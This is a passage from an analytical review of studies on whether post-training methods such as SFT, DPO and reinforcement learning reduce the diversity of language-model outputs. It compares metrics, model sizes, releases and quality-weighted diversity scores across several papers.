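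Jiang and colleagues place more emphasis on the similarity between different models' outputs, which averaged 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models returned an identical motto for a self-help page. Shared training data could produce such overlap without post-training, and Jiang and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

### Larger and smaller models

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family often produce less diverse outputs than smaller ones. The next table shows their scores for two open families alongside the mean similarities that Jiang and colleagues report for the same models.

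| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.10 | 3.24 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | – | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 | 0.86 |

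Gemma 2 fits the conclusion, but the Llama series mixes three releases, which matters most at 70B. At that size, Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.3, which is far more repetitive than Llama 3.1 70B by embedding similarity. Within the 3.1 release, the 8B and 70B models are almost equally repetitive. Much of the apparent drop in diversity from 8B to 70B may therefore come from the change of release.

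Qwen2.5 allows a cleaner comparison because its seven sizes come from one release. From 0.5B to 72B, mean similarity is 0.68, 0.73, 0.79, 0.83, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.86. Most of the rise happens below 7B, where larger models also make fewer mistakes. Muddled answers lower the similarity, so part of the rise may come from having fewer of them.

The utility column takes quality into account. A reward model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and an answer that repeats an earlier one earns nothing. Later answers count for less, because Zhang and colleagues assume that a user who has read one answer asks for another with probability p = 0.8:

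utility = ((1 − p) / (1 − p¹⁰)) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · nᵢ · uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the rating of answer i, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it isn't. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24, while one that gives ten different answers rated 4 scores 4. Llama 3.2 1B has the most distinct answers of all 20 models but a lower utility than Llama 3.1 8B, so many of its extra answers must be poor. Gemma 2 2B still has a higher utility than the larger Gemma 2 models.

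*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* reports the opposite effect of size. It pairs 7B or 8B Llama models with 70B ones, and on creative writing the larger models have higher effective semantic diversity, a measure that takes quality into account (d = 0.53). When the judge model rates dissimilarity alone, the larger models are slightly less diverse on the same task (d = −0.20). The two measures differ most among base models, where d is 3.35 with quality included and −1.21 without it.

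The reversal happens because the weighting multiplies each pair's dissimilarity by the quality of both stories. If two stories by a small model have a dissimilarity of 0.8 and a quality of 0.4 each, the pair scores 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.13. If two stories by a larger model have a dissimilarity of 0.7 and a quality of 0.6 each, the pair scores 0.25. Because the score includes quality twice, a moderate gain in quality outweighs a small loss of variety.

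The figure of 3.35 is large but rests on only six comparisons, from two pairs of base models under three prompt templates. Its p-value of 0.031 is the lowest the test can give for that many. The unweighted difference of −1.21 narrowly misses significance (p = 0.062). On programming tasks, larger base models were more diverse even without weighting for quality (d = 0.80).

Quality weighting doesn't fully resolve the conflict, since utility also falls from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B. The difference in release may explain this, as may the different ways the two metrics treat near-repeats. Two good stories with much the same plot still have some effective semantic diversity, but the second would add nothing to utility.

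A difference in diversity between small and large assistants also doesn't show that tuning removes more diversity from large ones. In creative writing, the unweighted gap between small and large models already existed among the base models and was smaller among the tuned ones (d = −0.26). In Kirk and colleagues' OPT experiment, a more direct test, the loss followed the same pattern across sizes.

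Smaller models have a clear advantage in unique programs per parameter, and models of around 500 million parameters are often the most efficient. This measures efficiency relative to model size, rather than diversity alone. A 70B model has 140 times as many parameters as a 0.5B model, so even if all the larger model's programs were valid and unique, the smaller one would match its efficiency with one unique valid program in every 140 attempts.

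### Successive releases

Jiang and colleagues include several releases from the same developers in their full results but don't analyse them as a series. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model's mean similarity exceeded 0.8.

| Model line | Releases, oldest first | Prompts above 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May, August, November 2024 | 76, 81, 87 |
| Claude Haiku | 3, 3.5 | 81, 89 |
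| Claude Sonnet | 3, 3.5 | 84, 83 |
| Gemini Flash | 1.5, 2.0 | 88, 81 |
| Llama 70B | 3.1, 3.3 | 67, 81 |
| Gemma 2B | 1.1, 2 | 56, 65 |
| Mistral 7B | v0.1, v0.2, v0.3 | 66, 78, 69 |
| Qwen 4B | 1.5, 3 | 52, 88 |
| Qwen 14B | 1.5, 2.5, 3 | 70, 69, 83 |
| Qwen 72B | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 85, 70, 74 |

Repetition rose in more model lines than it fell in, but not steadily, and differences of a few points on 100 prompts mean little. It rose most steeply in Qwen 4B, whose latest version also lost the most diversity in Samuel and colleagues' comparison. Repetition fell in Gemini Flash, and Zhang and colleagues likewise counted more distinct answers from Gemini 2.0 Pro (2.25) than from Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.85). OpenAI's reasoning model o1, from December 2024, exceeded 0.8 on only 64% of prompts, a much smaller share than the GPT-4o release of the month before.

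In a partial update for 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 50 metaphors on each of twelve topics from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest being Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The mean similarity within a model was 0.805. They consider this consistent with the earlier survey and argue that the figure would have dropped if newer models were no longer so repetitive.

That argument holds only for the group as a whole. The 15 models include GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which Jiang and colleagues had already tested, and an average over all of them could hide an improvement in the newest models. Writing metaphors is also a narrow task. The developers keep the base models of all 15 private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the repetition came from tuning.

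Measuring how the loss changes across generations would require scoring base and tuned checkpoints from successive releases on the same prompts with the same measure. Such checkpoints exist for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, but their drops of 42% and 32% in the first table were measured with different metrics on different prompts, so they don't show that the newer recipe preserves more diversity.

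## Does the loss depend on the tuning method or on the training data?

Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training removes most of the diversity. Karouzos and colleagues list earlier studies that attributed the loss to DPO in stories, to reward-based tuning in creative tasks, and to SFT in reasoning. But each stage has its own training data, so a large drop at one stage could come from the method or from the data. One could separate the two by training copies of the same model with the same method on different data. Olmo 3's developers came close to this experiment when they trained several models from one base on different data.

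### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints, each with seven billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other twelve come from three training routes.

The Think route produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. All of its SFT examples come from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. After SFT, the route applies DPO and then RLVR.

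The Instruct route has the same three stages but produces a model that answers directly. Its SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The developers removed the reasoning traces and added examples of function calling, in which a model sends requests to other software. The DPO data was also more varied and included pairs from longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged.

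RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies RLVR directly to the base model. Four of its six versions use different rewards (for maths, code, following instructions, and a general mixture), and the other two are later maths and code models that were trained for longer.

The 15 test tasks include summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and questions about contested values, and most have 500 prompts. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so the scores cover only the final answers. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

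| Route | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct finish with about the same diversity but lose it at different stages. Instruct had more diversity than Think after SFT, and DPO also removed a larger share of it, more than a third compared with about a tenth for Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has few differences to amplify when a model's answers are already alike, though they did not test this explanation. RLVR raised diversity in one model and lowered it in the other, although both used the same RLVR method.

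### What the averages hide

Instruct lost more diversity at SFT than at DPO on nine of the 15 tasks that Karouzos and colleagues scored, although they describe it as a model that loses its diversity at DPO. It lost more at DPO on the other six: two sets of news summaries, two sets of maths problems, a test of predicting a program's output, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On those six, Instruct lost an average of 16 points at SFT and 49 at DPO, while Think lost 64 at SFT and 5 at DPO.

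The two routes look much more alike on four open-ended tasks: general instructions (Alpaca), story prompts (WritingPrompts), contested topics (PRISM) and real users' requests (WildBench). On average, Think lost 60 points at SFT and 5 at DPO, while Instruct lost 56 at SFT and about 10 at DPO. The broader data therefore made little difference on the tasks where people are most likely to want variety.

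On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and RLVR then lowered it by 37. The effect of each stage varies, even within one model.

### How well the comparison isolates the data

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, so the 38-point loss combines a large fall with a partial recovery. On average, diversity fell from 100% in the base model to 38% after Think's SFT, rose to 62% after Instruct's SFT, then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after RLVR.

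This sequence makes it hard to compare the two datasets cleanly. But the second round of SFT raised diversity by 24 points, so SFT does not always narrow a model's outputs. Its effect depends on the starting model and the examples. The recovery was small on the four open-ended tasks, where diversity rose only from about 40% to 44% of the base model's level, and on WildBench diversity fell.

The two datasets also differ in several ways. The Instruct data have more sources, no reasoning traces and different kinds of task, and any of these could have produced the recovery. Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the number of teachers, and they advise developers who value diversity not to take all their SFT answers from one or two models. This advice is plausible because, as Dierking and colleagues argue, SFT pulls a model toward the distribution of its example answers, and two similar teachers probably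 provide a narrow one. But nobody varied the number of teachers alone, and each route has only one training run.

Karouzos and colleagues mostly write that the loss "co-varies" with the data, which is accurate. But in their abstract they conclude that the composition of the data determines the collapse during training. One could test this by training fresh copies of the base model on the same prompts, with answers from one, two or many teachers. Karouzos and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

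The sampling temperature of 0.6 is a smaller problem. Karouzos and colleagues also tested the base model at its recommended settings, and its embedding distance was 11% lower at 0.6 than at those settings, far too small a drop to account for Think's loss of 62%. They did not repeat the test on the tuned models, so the results do not show how much diversity those models would regain at a higher temperature.

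### Switching off the reasoning

The Think and Instruct models differ in output format as well as training data. The Think models write a long chain of reasoning first, which might determine the answer and so reduce variety. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss lies in the models' weights.

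Their scores support this on twelve of the fifteen tasks, where the final Think model's embedding distance moved by less than 0.06 in either direction. The three summarisation tasks don't fit:

| Summaries of | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning | Win rate with reasoning | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
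| News (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

The middle columns show embedding distance, and the win rate is how often a judge model preferred the model's summary to a reference summary. Without reasoning, the model regained 84% of its lost diversity on Reddit posts and 69% on CNN/DailyMail. But the summaries were much worse, so some of the regained variety may be variation among bad summaries. The reasoning format is therefore not the main cause of the loss on most tasks, but removing it can restore some diversity.

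The experiment also leaves open whether the loss can be repaired after training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that inference-time changes alone cannot address it, but they tried only this one.

### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity. The RL-Zero models improved much less than the others, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its diversity. A judge model preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for the final Think and Instruct models. The RL-Zero models' accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

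One exception is the code model with longer training. It solved about two-thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, far more than the base model. Its embedding distance on those problems was 0.439, slightly above the base model's 0.411. Accuracy can therefore rise substantially without a fall in embedding distance, although this measure includes failed programs as well as working ones.

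Despite the 93% average, three of the six RL-Zero models lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's diversity on Alpaca's general instructions. These models had no SFT and no preference tuning, so neither stage is necessary for a substantial loss.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the type of reward matters, and that code rewards narrow outputs most because a program either passes or fails. But on the eight tasks outside code, maths and factual reasoning, the code model with longer training kept about 93% of the base model's diversity, while the code model with shorter training kept about 83%. If code rewards steadily narrowed a model's outputs, one would expect the model with longer training to have kept less diversity.

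None of this tests RLHF, because RL-Zero uses automatic checks instead of human preferences. Evidence on preference tuning comes partly from another paper by the same team, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity under Domain Shift* (2026). Domain shift means a model must work on a different kind of text from the one it was tuned on. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the paper, how developers adapt a model to the new domain matters more than which preference-tuning objective they use. This also suggests that the name of the tuning method is a poor guide to its effects.

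### The case against DPO in storytelling

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) concluded instead, in *Mind the Gap*, that DPO causes most of the loss. They chose 53 Reddit story prompts, each with at least 50 human stories, and compared those stories with ones by Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two generations of OLMo. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt at temperature 1. All five assistants were less diverse than their base models in both wording and meaning, which extends the before-and-after evidence to Gemma and Mistral. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest loss.

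Base models often responded to a bare prompt with repetitive text or something other than a story. To prevent this, Peeperkorn and colleagues started each of the 50 stories with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. This made the comparison fairer, but the different openings also added some variety to every model's stories, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from 50 attempts at an identical prompt.

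Peeperkorn and colleagues scored the checkpoint from each training stage of the two OLMo models. Diversity declined after both SFT and DPO on measures that compare stories written for the same prompt with one another. The case that DPO in particular causes the loss is based on two other measures, Recall and Mauve, which compare the models' stories with the human ones across all prompts.

Recall is the share of human stories that are close to at least one model-written story in embedding space. A human story counts as close if it is no farther away than the model-written story's third-nearest neighbour among the model's stories. Recall drops when the model's stories bunch together, but also when they move away from human writing as a group. If DPO gave every story a more polished style without making the plots more alike, Recall could fall sharply while the distances between the model's stories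 stayed the same. Mauve has a similar problem because it combines quality and diversity in one score, as Peeperkorn and colleagues acknowledge. The sharp drop at DPO therefore shows that the stories became less like the human collection, but perhaps only part of that change is a loss of diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues drew their story prompts from the same Reddit collection and found that SFT caused most of the diversity loss. Two studies of OLMo 2 7B, one of the models that Peeperkorn and colleagues tested, found the same. The next table compares these results. The branching-factor results come from Yang and colleagues, who used eleven story plots. One set of their models comes from RLHFlow, an open project that published checkpoints for several tuning methods.

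| Model | Task and measure | Fall at SFT | Fall at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Stories, embedding distance | 56% | 6% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Stories, embedding distance | 49% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Instructions, progressive conditional surprise | 32% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Stories, branching factor | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Stories, branching factor | 14.9% | 25.6% |
| RLHFlow models | Stories, branching factor | 42% | 4% |
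| OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B | Stories, Recall and Mauve | Smaller | Larger, values not printed |

The falls are percentages of the base model's score, except in the two OLMo 2 branching-factor rows, which give the percentages Yang and colleagues report. In those rows, the two stages would rank in the same order if the DPO figure were a percentage of the SFT model's score instead.

SFT causes the larger fall in diversity in most of these comparisons. The three studies of OLMo 2 7B disagree, and their prompts or measures must explain why, since all three used the same family of checkpoints. The most likely reason is the use of human stories as the reference distribution.

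OLMo 2 13B is an exception within a single study. DPO reduced its branching factor more than SFT did, while the 7B model showed the reverse on the same plots. This fits the pattern in Olmo 3, where DPO removed more diversity when more remained after SFT. But eleven plots and one training run per size are too few to tell whether model size caused the difference. Yang and colleagues conclude only that the effect of each stage depends on the recipe and the scale.

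### DPO, PPO and iterative DPO

Unlike the OLMo models, the RLHFlow checkpoints allow a comparison of preference-tuning methods. SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training with either DPO or PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm in Kirk and colleagues' experiment) reduced it to 2.17. SFT therefore accounts for about 90% of the total fall, and the choice between DPO and PPO made no visible difference.

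Iterative DPO preserved more breadth than PPO or ordinary DPO. Developers collect preference pairs once for ordinary DPO, but for iterative DPO they collect new pairs from the model's own answers as training proceeds. Yang and colleagues suggest that this exposes the model to good answers that a fixed set of pairs would miss. However, PPO normally trains on freshly generated answers too, and here it narrowed the model as much as ordinary DPO did, so fresh answers alone can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues treat the result as a case study, not a general ranking of methods.

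These figures also describe token probabilities, not finished stories. In Yang and colleagues' samples, the branching factor correlated only weakly with lexical diversity. The small drop under PPO is therefore compatible with the large loss of diversity that Kirk and colleagues found between summaries.

### Do methods designed to preserve variety work?

If the training method or data cause the loss, changing them should reduce it. Slocum and colleagues proposed changing the objective. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, starts from the fact that the KL penalty has two parts:

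KL(p, q) = CE(p, q) − H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the tuned model's answers, which is higher when they are more varied. CE(p, q), the cross-entropy, is higher when the tuned model gives answers that the reference model considers unlikely. Ordinary RLHF multiplies both parts by β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own coefficient, here written α, and maximises

average reward + α · H(p) − β · CE(p, q)

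The best possible model is then

p(y) = q(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α) / Z

In the earlier example, where two answers are equally likely and raters split 80–20, setting α to 1 keeps that split for any value of β.

If α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the formula, an answer that is 1,000 times less likely than another under the reference model becomes about half as likely as the other after tuning, when both have the same reward. That could make an unusual plot more likely to appear, but it could do the same for nonsense unless the reward model reliably penalises it.

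Training with the single coefficient β and then sampling whole answers at temperature α/β would give the same optimum. Ordinary temperature sampling adjusts probabilities one token at a time, so it does not produce the same distribution. Slocum and colleagues report that their method gives a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising the temperature.

Peeperkorn and colleagues tried to restore variety without retraining. Their method, conformative decoding, mixes the assistant's token probabilities with those of its base model. It considers only tokens that already have a reasonable probability under the assistant, which keeps out most of the base model's errors. Suppose the assistant gives "rose" a probability of 0.9 and "tulip" 0.1, while the base model gives each 0.5. An equal mixture of their log-probabilities lowers "rose" to 0.75. In the story experiment, the method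 increased per-prompt diversity for four of the five assistants and maintained quality. Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least diversity, did not improve on those measures. The gains were modest, but they show that some of the loss can be reversed at inference when the base model is available.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced another approach, DivPO, which keeps the DPO objective but changes the preference pairs. The model writes a pool of answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. DivPO then selects a rare, high-scoring answer as the preferred one and a common, low-scoring answer as the rejected one. The paper reported 45.6% more diversity in the attributes of invented people and 74.6% more in stories, with little change in quality.

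Samuel and colleagues found no such gains when they tested DivPO on their three assistants. Diversity changed by 0%, −6% and −4%. Retraining the assistants with ReDiPO, their own way of using DPO, increased the number of distinct answers by 33% to 134%.

The two sets of DivPO results come from different tests. In the original study, an invented person with a new name and occupation counts as more diverse. Samuel and colleagues used NoveltyBench, whose classifier is meant to ignore superficial changes such as new character names. They also used a wide range of open-ended prompts, while responses in the invented-person task always contain the same few attributes. Their result shows that the original gains don't automatically carry over to other models and prompts, though it doesn't refute those gains.

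The choice of pairs may also explain why ReDiPO did better. In a DivPO pair, the preferred answer is both better and rarer, so the model can satisfy the objective by learning only what makes an answer good. The two answers in a ReDiPO pair have similar reward scores and the preferred one is less redundant, so redundancy is the main difference the model can learn from. This explanation is untested, and ReDiPO's results come from the team that designed it.

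Still, unlike in the Olmo 3 study, Samuel and colleagues chose the training data themselves. Both methods they compared use DPO and differ mainly in how they select the preference pairs, yet only one made the assistants more diverse. This is the most direct evidence that DPO's effect on diversity depends on its data.

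## Does the loss disappear when only good outputs are counted?

Most of the losses described so far come from measures that ignore quality, and base models write a lot of bad text. If much of their apparent variety is broken or off-topic output, a model that stops producing it will look less diverse even though its users have lost nothing. *Does Instruction Tuning Reduce Diversity?*, an early workshop paper by Shypula, Li and colleagues, reported that preference tuning can make programs more varied in what they compute but the code itself more alike. The same team's full study, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (COLM 2025), reports the strongest result against the claim that post-training reduces diversity.

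### How bad text raises a diversity score

Random text scores high on most diversity measures. Two strings of random words share almost no word sequences, so distinct-n and EAD come out near their maximum. The strings also have no common topic, so their embeddings will usually lie far apart, though encoders are trained mostly on human-written text and it is hard to predict how they will place gibberish.

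A modest share of bad answers can inflate the average distance between outputs. Suppose, with invented figures, that good stories written for one prompt are 0.3 apart in cosine distance and that an incoherent story is 0.9 away from every other story. If every story is good, the mean distance is 0.30. If a quarter are incoherent, only 56% of pairs consist of two good stories, and the mean rises to 0.56. Tuning that only replaced the incoherent stories with ordinary good ones would then appear to remove 47% of the model's diversity.

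Bad text can also lower a diversity score. When a base model falls into a loop, as davinci did in some of its stories, it repeats the same words. But when a model fails differently each time, its failures raise the score.

Shypula and colleagues show this with three Llama 3.1 models that wrote programs at a range of temperatures. The base model was the most diverse by embedding distance, although very few of its programs ran. A different encoder gave the same ranking. When GPT-4o mini rated how similar the programs were, its scores mostly tracked the temperature and didn't seem to reflect quality. By contrast, effective semantic diversity was low both at very low temperatures, where models repeat themselves, and at very high ones, where their programs stop working.

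### A test that runs the programs

The team chose programs because a computer can check whether a program works and what it does, so the main test needs no human raters or judge model. They started from competitive programming problems in IBM's CodeNet collection and removed the task from each. The resulting 108 prompts describe only the input, with an example and the name and input types of the function to write, so the model decides what to compute. One prompt, for instance, describes sets of four real numbers and asks for a function that processes them.

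Nineteen models each wrote 32 programs per prompt. Four were base models (Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion). The other fifteen were tuned versions of these, either Meta's assistants or Tulu models, for which the Allen Institute published separate checkpoints after SFT, DPO and, for Tulu 3, reinforcement learning. Every model received each prompt in three forms: alone, with two worked examples, and with two examples that described the function before writing it.

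Each problem has at least ten test inputs, and a program is valid if it runs without an error and produces some output on all of them. Two valid programs count as the same if their outputs match on every test input. Two programs that both add up the numbers therefore count once, even if one uses a loop and the other a built-in function. If two programs differ only on a rare input that the tests miss, they are wrongly counted as the same, which lowers the diversity score.

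The bar for "valid" is low, however. A program that returns 7 for every input passes, and one that always returns 8 counts as a different program. The comparison also includes the type of each output, so two programs that return the same numbers in different kinds of container count as different. When the team repeated the experiment and required every output to be a list of integers, the rise from base to tuned models was nearly the same (d = 1.27, compared with 1.34 in the main test), so differences of format are not the main source of the result. Trivial programs could still be, since one that always returns the same list of integers would pass.

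### More distinct programs, and more repetition

The main score for programs counts distinct ones that work:

unique-count score = number of distinct valid programs / K

with K = 32 here. The table gives the size of each change as Cohen's d.

| Stages compared | Share of programs that run | Unique-count score | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to all tuned versions | +1.33 | +1.34 | −1.53 |
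| Base to SFT | +1.37 | +1.36 | −0.42 |
| Base to reinforcement learning | +1.67 | +1.54 | −2.12 |
| SFT to DPO | +0.51 | +0.39 | −1.52 |
| SFT to reinforcement learning | +3.19 | +2.49 | −2.29 |

Post-training narrows what these models write when diversity is measured by embedding distance, but broadens it when measured by the unique-count score, which closely follows the share of programs that run. The gain from SFT to DPO is not statistically significant in either column, while the gain from SFT to reinforcement learning is significant. That second gain covers two steps, because the team classed a model that went through DPO and then reinforcement learning as a reinforcement learning model.

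When Shypula and colleagues dropped every program that failed, the remaining programs from the models with reinforcement learning were now less varied than those from the SFT models (d = −3.12). The p-value of 0.004 is the lowest that nine comparisons can give, so all nine must have differed in the same direction. Working programs from DPO models were also less varied than those from SFT models, but that difference narrowly missed significance (d = −0.71, p = 0.052).

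Reinforcement learning reduced the variety among working programs, but it produced so many more working programs that 32 attempts still included a larger number of distinct ones. The nine comparisons come from only three models trained with reinforcement learning, all Tulu versions of Llama 3.1. The valid-only test also leaves out the base models, so it can't show whether a base model's few working programs are more varied than a tuned model's many.

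### Two formulas that can disagree

The valid-only test needed a different formula, because the unique-count score falls as the number of programs grows. Take a model that can write only four different programs. If all four turn up among 8 valid attempts, it scores 4/8 = 0.50. If it makes 28 valid attempts, it scores 4/28 = 0.14, although its range hasn't changed. The team therefore switched to the share of pairs that differ:

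pairwise score = (2 / (K(K − 1))) · Σ d(i, j), summed over pairs i < j

Here d(i, j) is 1 if programs i and j count as different and 0 if they don't. If a model is equally likely to write any of four different programs, two random attempts differ 75% of the time, no matter how many attempts it makes.

The two formulas can rank the same models in opposite orders if failed programs stay in the sample. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid and 7 of those are distinct. Its tuned version writes 28 valid programs, but these are just 4 distinct programs written 7 times each.

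| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs out of 32 | 8 | 28 |
| Distinct valid programs | 7 | 4 |
| Unique-count score | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Pairwise score, using the rule in the main text | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Pairwise score, using the rule in the appendix | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Pairwise score among valid programs only | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The rule in the main text sets d to 1 if only one program in a pair is valid, or if both are valid but do different things, and to 0 otherwise. The 32 programs form 496 pairs. For the base model, d is 1 for 219 pairs, of which 192 contain one valid and one invalid program and only 27 contain two valid programs that do different things. For the tuned model, d is 1 for 406 pairs, of which 112 contain one valid and one invalid program and 294 contain two valid programs that do different things.

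That rule can give a model a higher score for producing broken programs. A model that writes the same working program 32 times scores 0, but it would score 0.52 if half of the copies crashed. The appendix to the latest version of the paper gives a different rule, under which any pair with an invalid program scores 0. This is surely closer to the intention, since the framework is meant to deny credit for broken output.

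The formulas disagree in this example because the pairwise score depends on how often two random programs both work, while the unique-count score ignores how often each program appears. Both programs work in only 6% of the base model's pairs, compared with 76% of the tuned model's. When both work, they differ in 96% of the base model's pairs and 78% of the tuned model's, but that advantage is too small to make up for the base model's many failures. The tuned model therefore scores higher on the pairwise formula, while the base model scores higher on unique count, by seven to four. Mixed pairs do not cause the disagreement, since the tuned model still scores higher under the appendix's rule, and by a larger ratio.

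The contradiction between the two rules does not undermine the programming results. According to the appendix, the team used the unique-count formula for most experiments, with a fixed 32 programs. They used the pairwise formula for the valid-only comparison, where no mixed pairs remain and both rules give the same number. The choice of formula would matter to anyone who applied the pairwise score, as the main text defines it, to all 32 programs.

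### Stories, where quality counts twice

Nobody can run a story to see whether it works. For 100 Reddit story prompts, the team had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of 32 random pairs per prompt, all on scales up to 1. The effective distance between two stories is

d(i, j) = quality(i) × quality(j) × (1 − similarity(i, j))

Diversity rises from base to tuned models on this score (d = 1.50), but without the quality terms, the judge's dissimilarity ratings fall sharply (d = −3.60).

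As in the comparison of small and large models, a gain in quality can outweigh a loss of variety because quality enters the score twice. If every story's quality doubled, the stories could lose up to three-quarters of their dissimilarity without lowering the score.

The paper's raw scores for its natural-language experiments show how much this matters. The next table covers Llama 3.1 and the Tulu 3 models built on it, all given the bare form of the prompt. The last column is a rough recalculation that multiplies average dissimilarity by average quality only once.

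| Model | Quality | Dissimilarity | Published score | Quality counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, base | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 8B, SFT | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 8B, PPO | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 70B, base | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 70B, SFT | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 70B, DPO | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 70B, PPO | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

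At 8B, the PPO model's texts are much more alike than the base model's, but its published score is nearly twice as high. When the score is recalculated to count quality only once, the two models are about level. At 70B, the PPO model scores slightly below its base model on the published score and well below it on the recalculated one. The SFT models have the highest scores at both sizes on both versions. These figures are stronger evidence that SFT increases usable variety than that preference tuning does, because the result for preference tuning depends on how heavily quality is weighted.

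Including both quality ratings makes sense because a pair of stories gives a reader real choice only if both are worth reading. But the square root of quality(i) × quality(j) would also be zero if either story were worthless, and it would rise only in proportion to quality. Using the product without the square root gives quality extra weight, and that choice affects the conclusion here.

The raw scores are also less uniform than an effect size of 1.50 suggests. They include 45 pairs of a tuned model and its base model, both given the same form of prompt. The tuned model has the higher published score in 30 of the 33 pairs that involve Tulu models, but in only 2 of the 12 that involve Meta's own assistants. Cohen's d for all 45 pairs is about 0.85, which may differ from 1.50 because the raw table covers more than the story prompts. Dissimilarity measured without regard to quality is lower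 for the tuned model in all 45 pairs.

Meta's assistants do badly because the judge gave their texts low marks. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 0.24 for quality, below its own base model's 0.29. Meta's tuning is unlikely to have made the model a worse writer, so the prompt format may not have suited the assistants. If so, the comparison understates their usable variety.

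In a smaller test with ten prompts each for creative writing, argument and brainstorming, the team also tried a threshold instead of multiplication, counting a pair only if the judge rated it as more than half dissimilar and the quality was above 0.5. On creative writing, the rise from base to tuned models was larger with the threshold (d = 1.67) than with the multiplied score (d = 0.80), so the rise does not depend on counting quality twice. The advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT was not statistically significant with either method.

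The story test depends entirely on a single judge, GPT-4.1 mini. If it scores the polished style of an assistant more highly, tuned models get higher quality scores, and the formula then gives them higher diversity scores too. Shypula and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's scores are harder to interpret than the results of running programs, and that models may exploit those scores. This is one reason they put more weight on code.

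### Usable variety and the number of attempts

The argument for counting only good outputs is that users have no use for the rest. A writer who asks for story premises will throw away the gibberish, and a researcher who generates programs as training data can use only those that run. If a model produces 32 different outputs and 30 are useless, the user has two usable options. A tuned model that offers four good options is more diverse from the user's point of view.

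This is convincing for anyone who takes a small, fixed number of outputs. It is less so for someone who can discard failures cheaply, as one can with programs. Imagine a tuned model whose programs work seven times out of eight and which chooses equally among four of them. Its base model succeeds only a quarter of the time but draws equally from a hundred. The expected number of distinct working programs is then:

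| Attempts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 32 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| 320 | 55 | 4.0 |

The tuned model does better with few attempts and the base model with many. Although the numbers are not estimates for real models, which rarely have such a hard limit, they show that a result at 32 attempts may not hold at 3,000. Shypula and colleagues raise the same issue when they compare models of different sizes, and they recommend testing whether some kinds of model run out of unique programs sooner than others.

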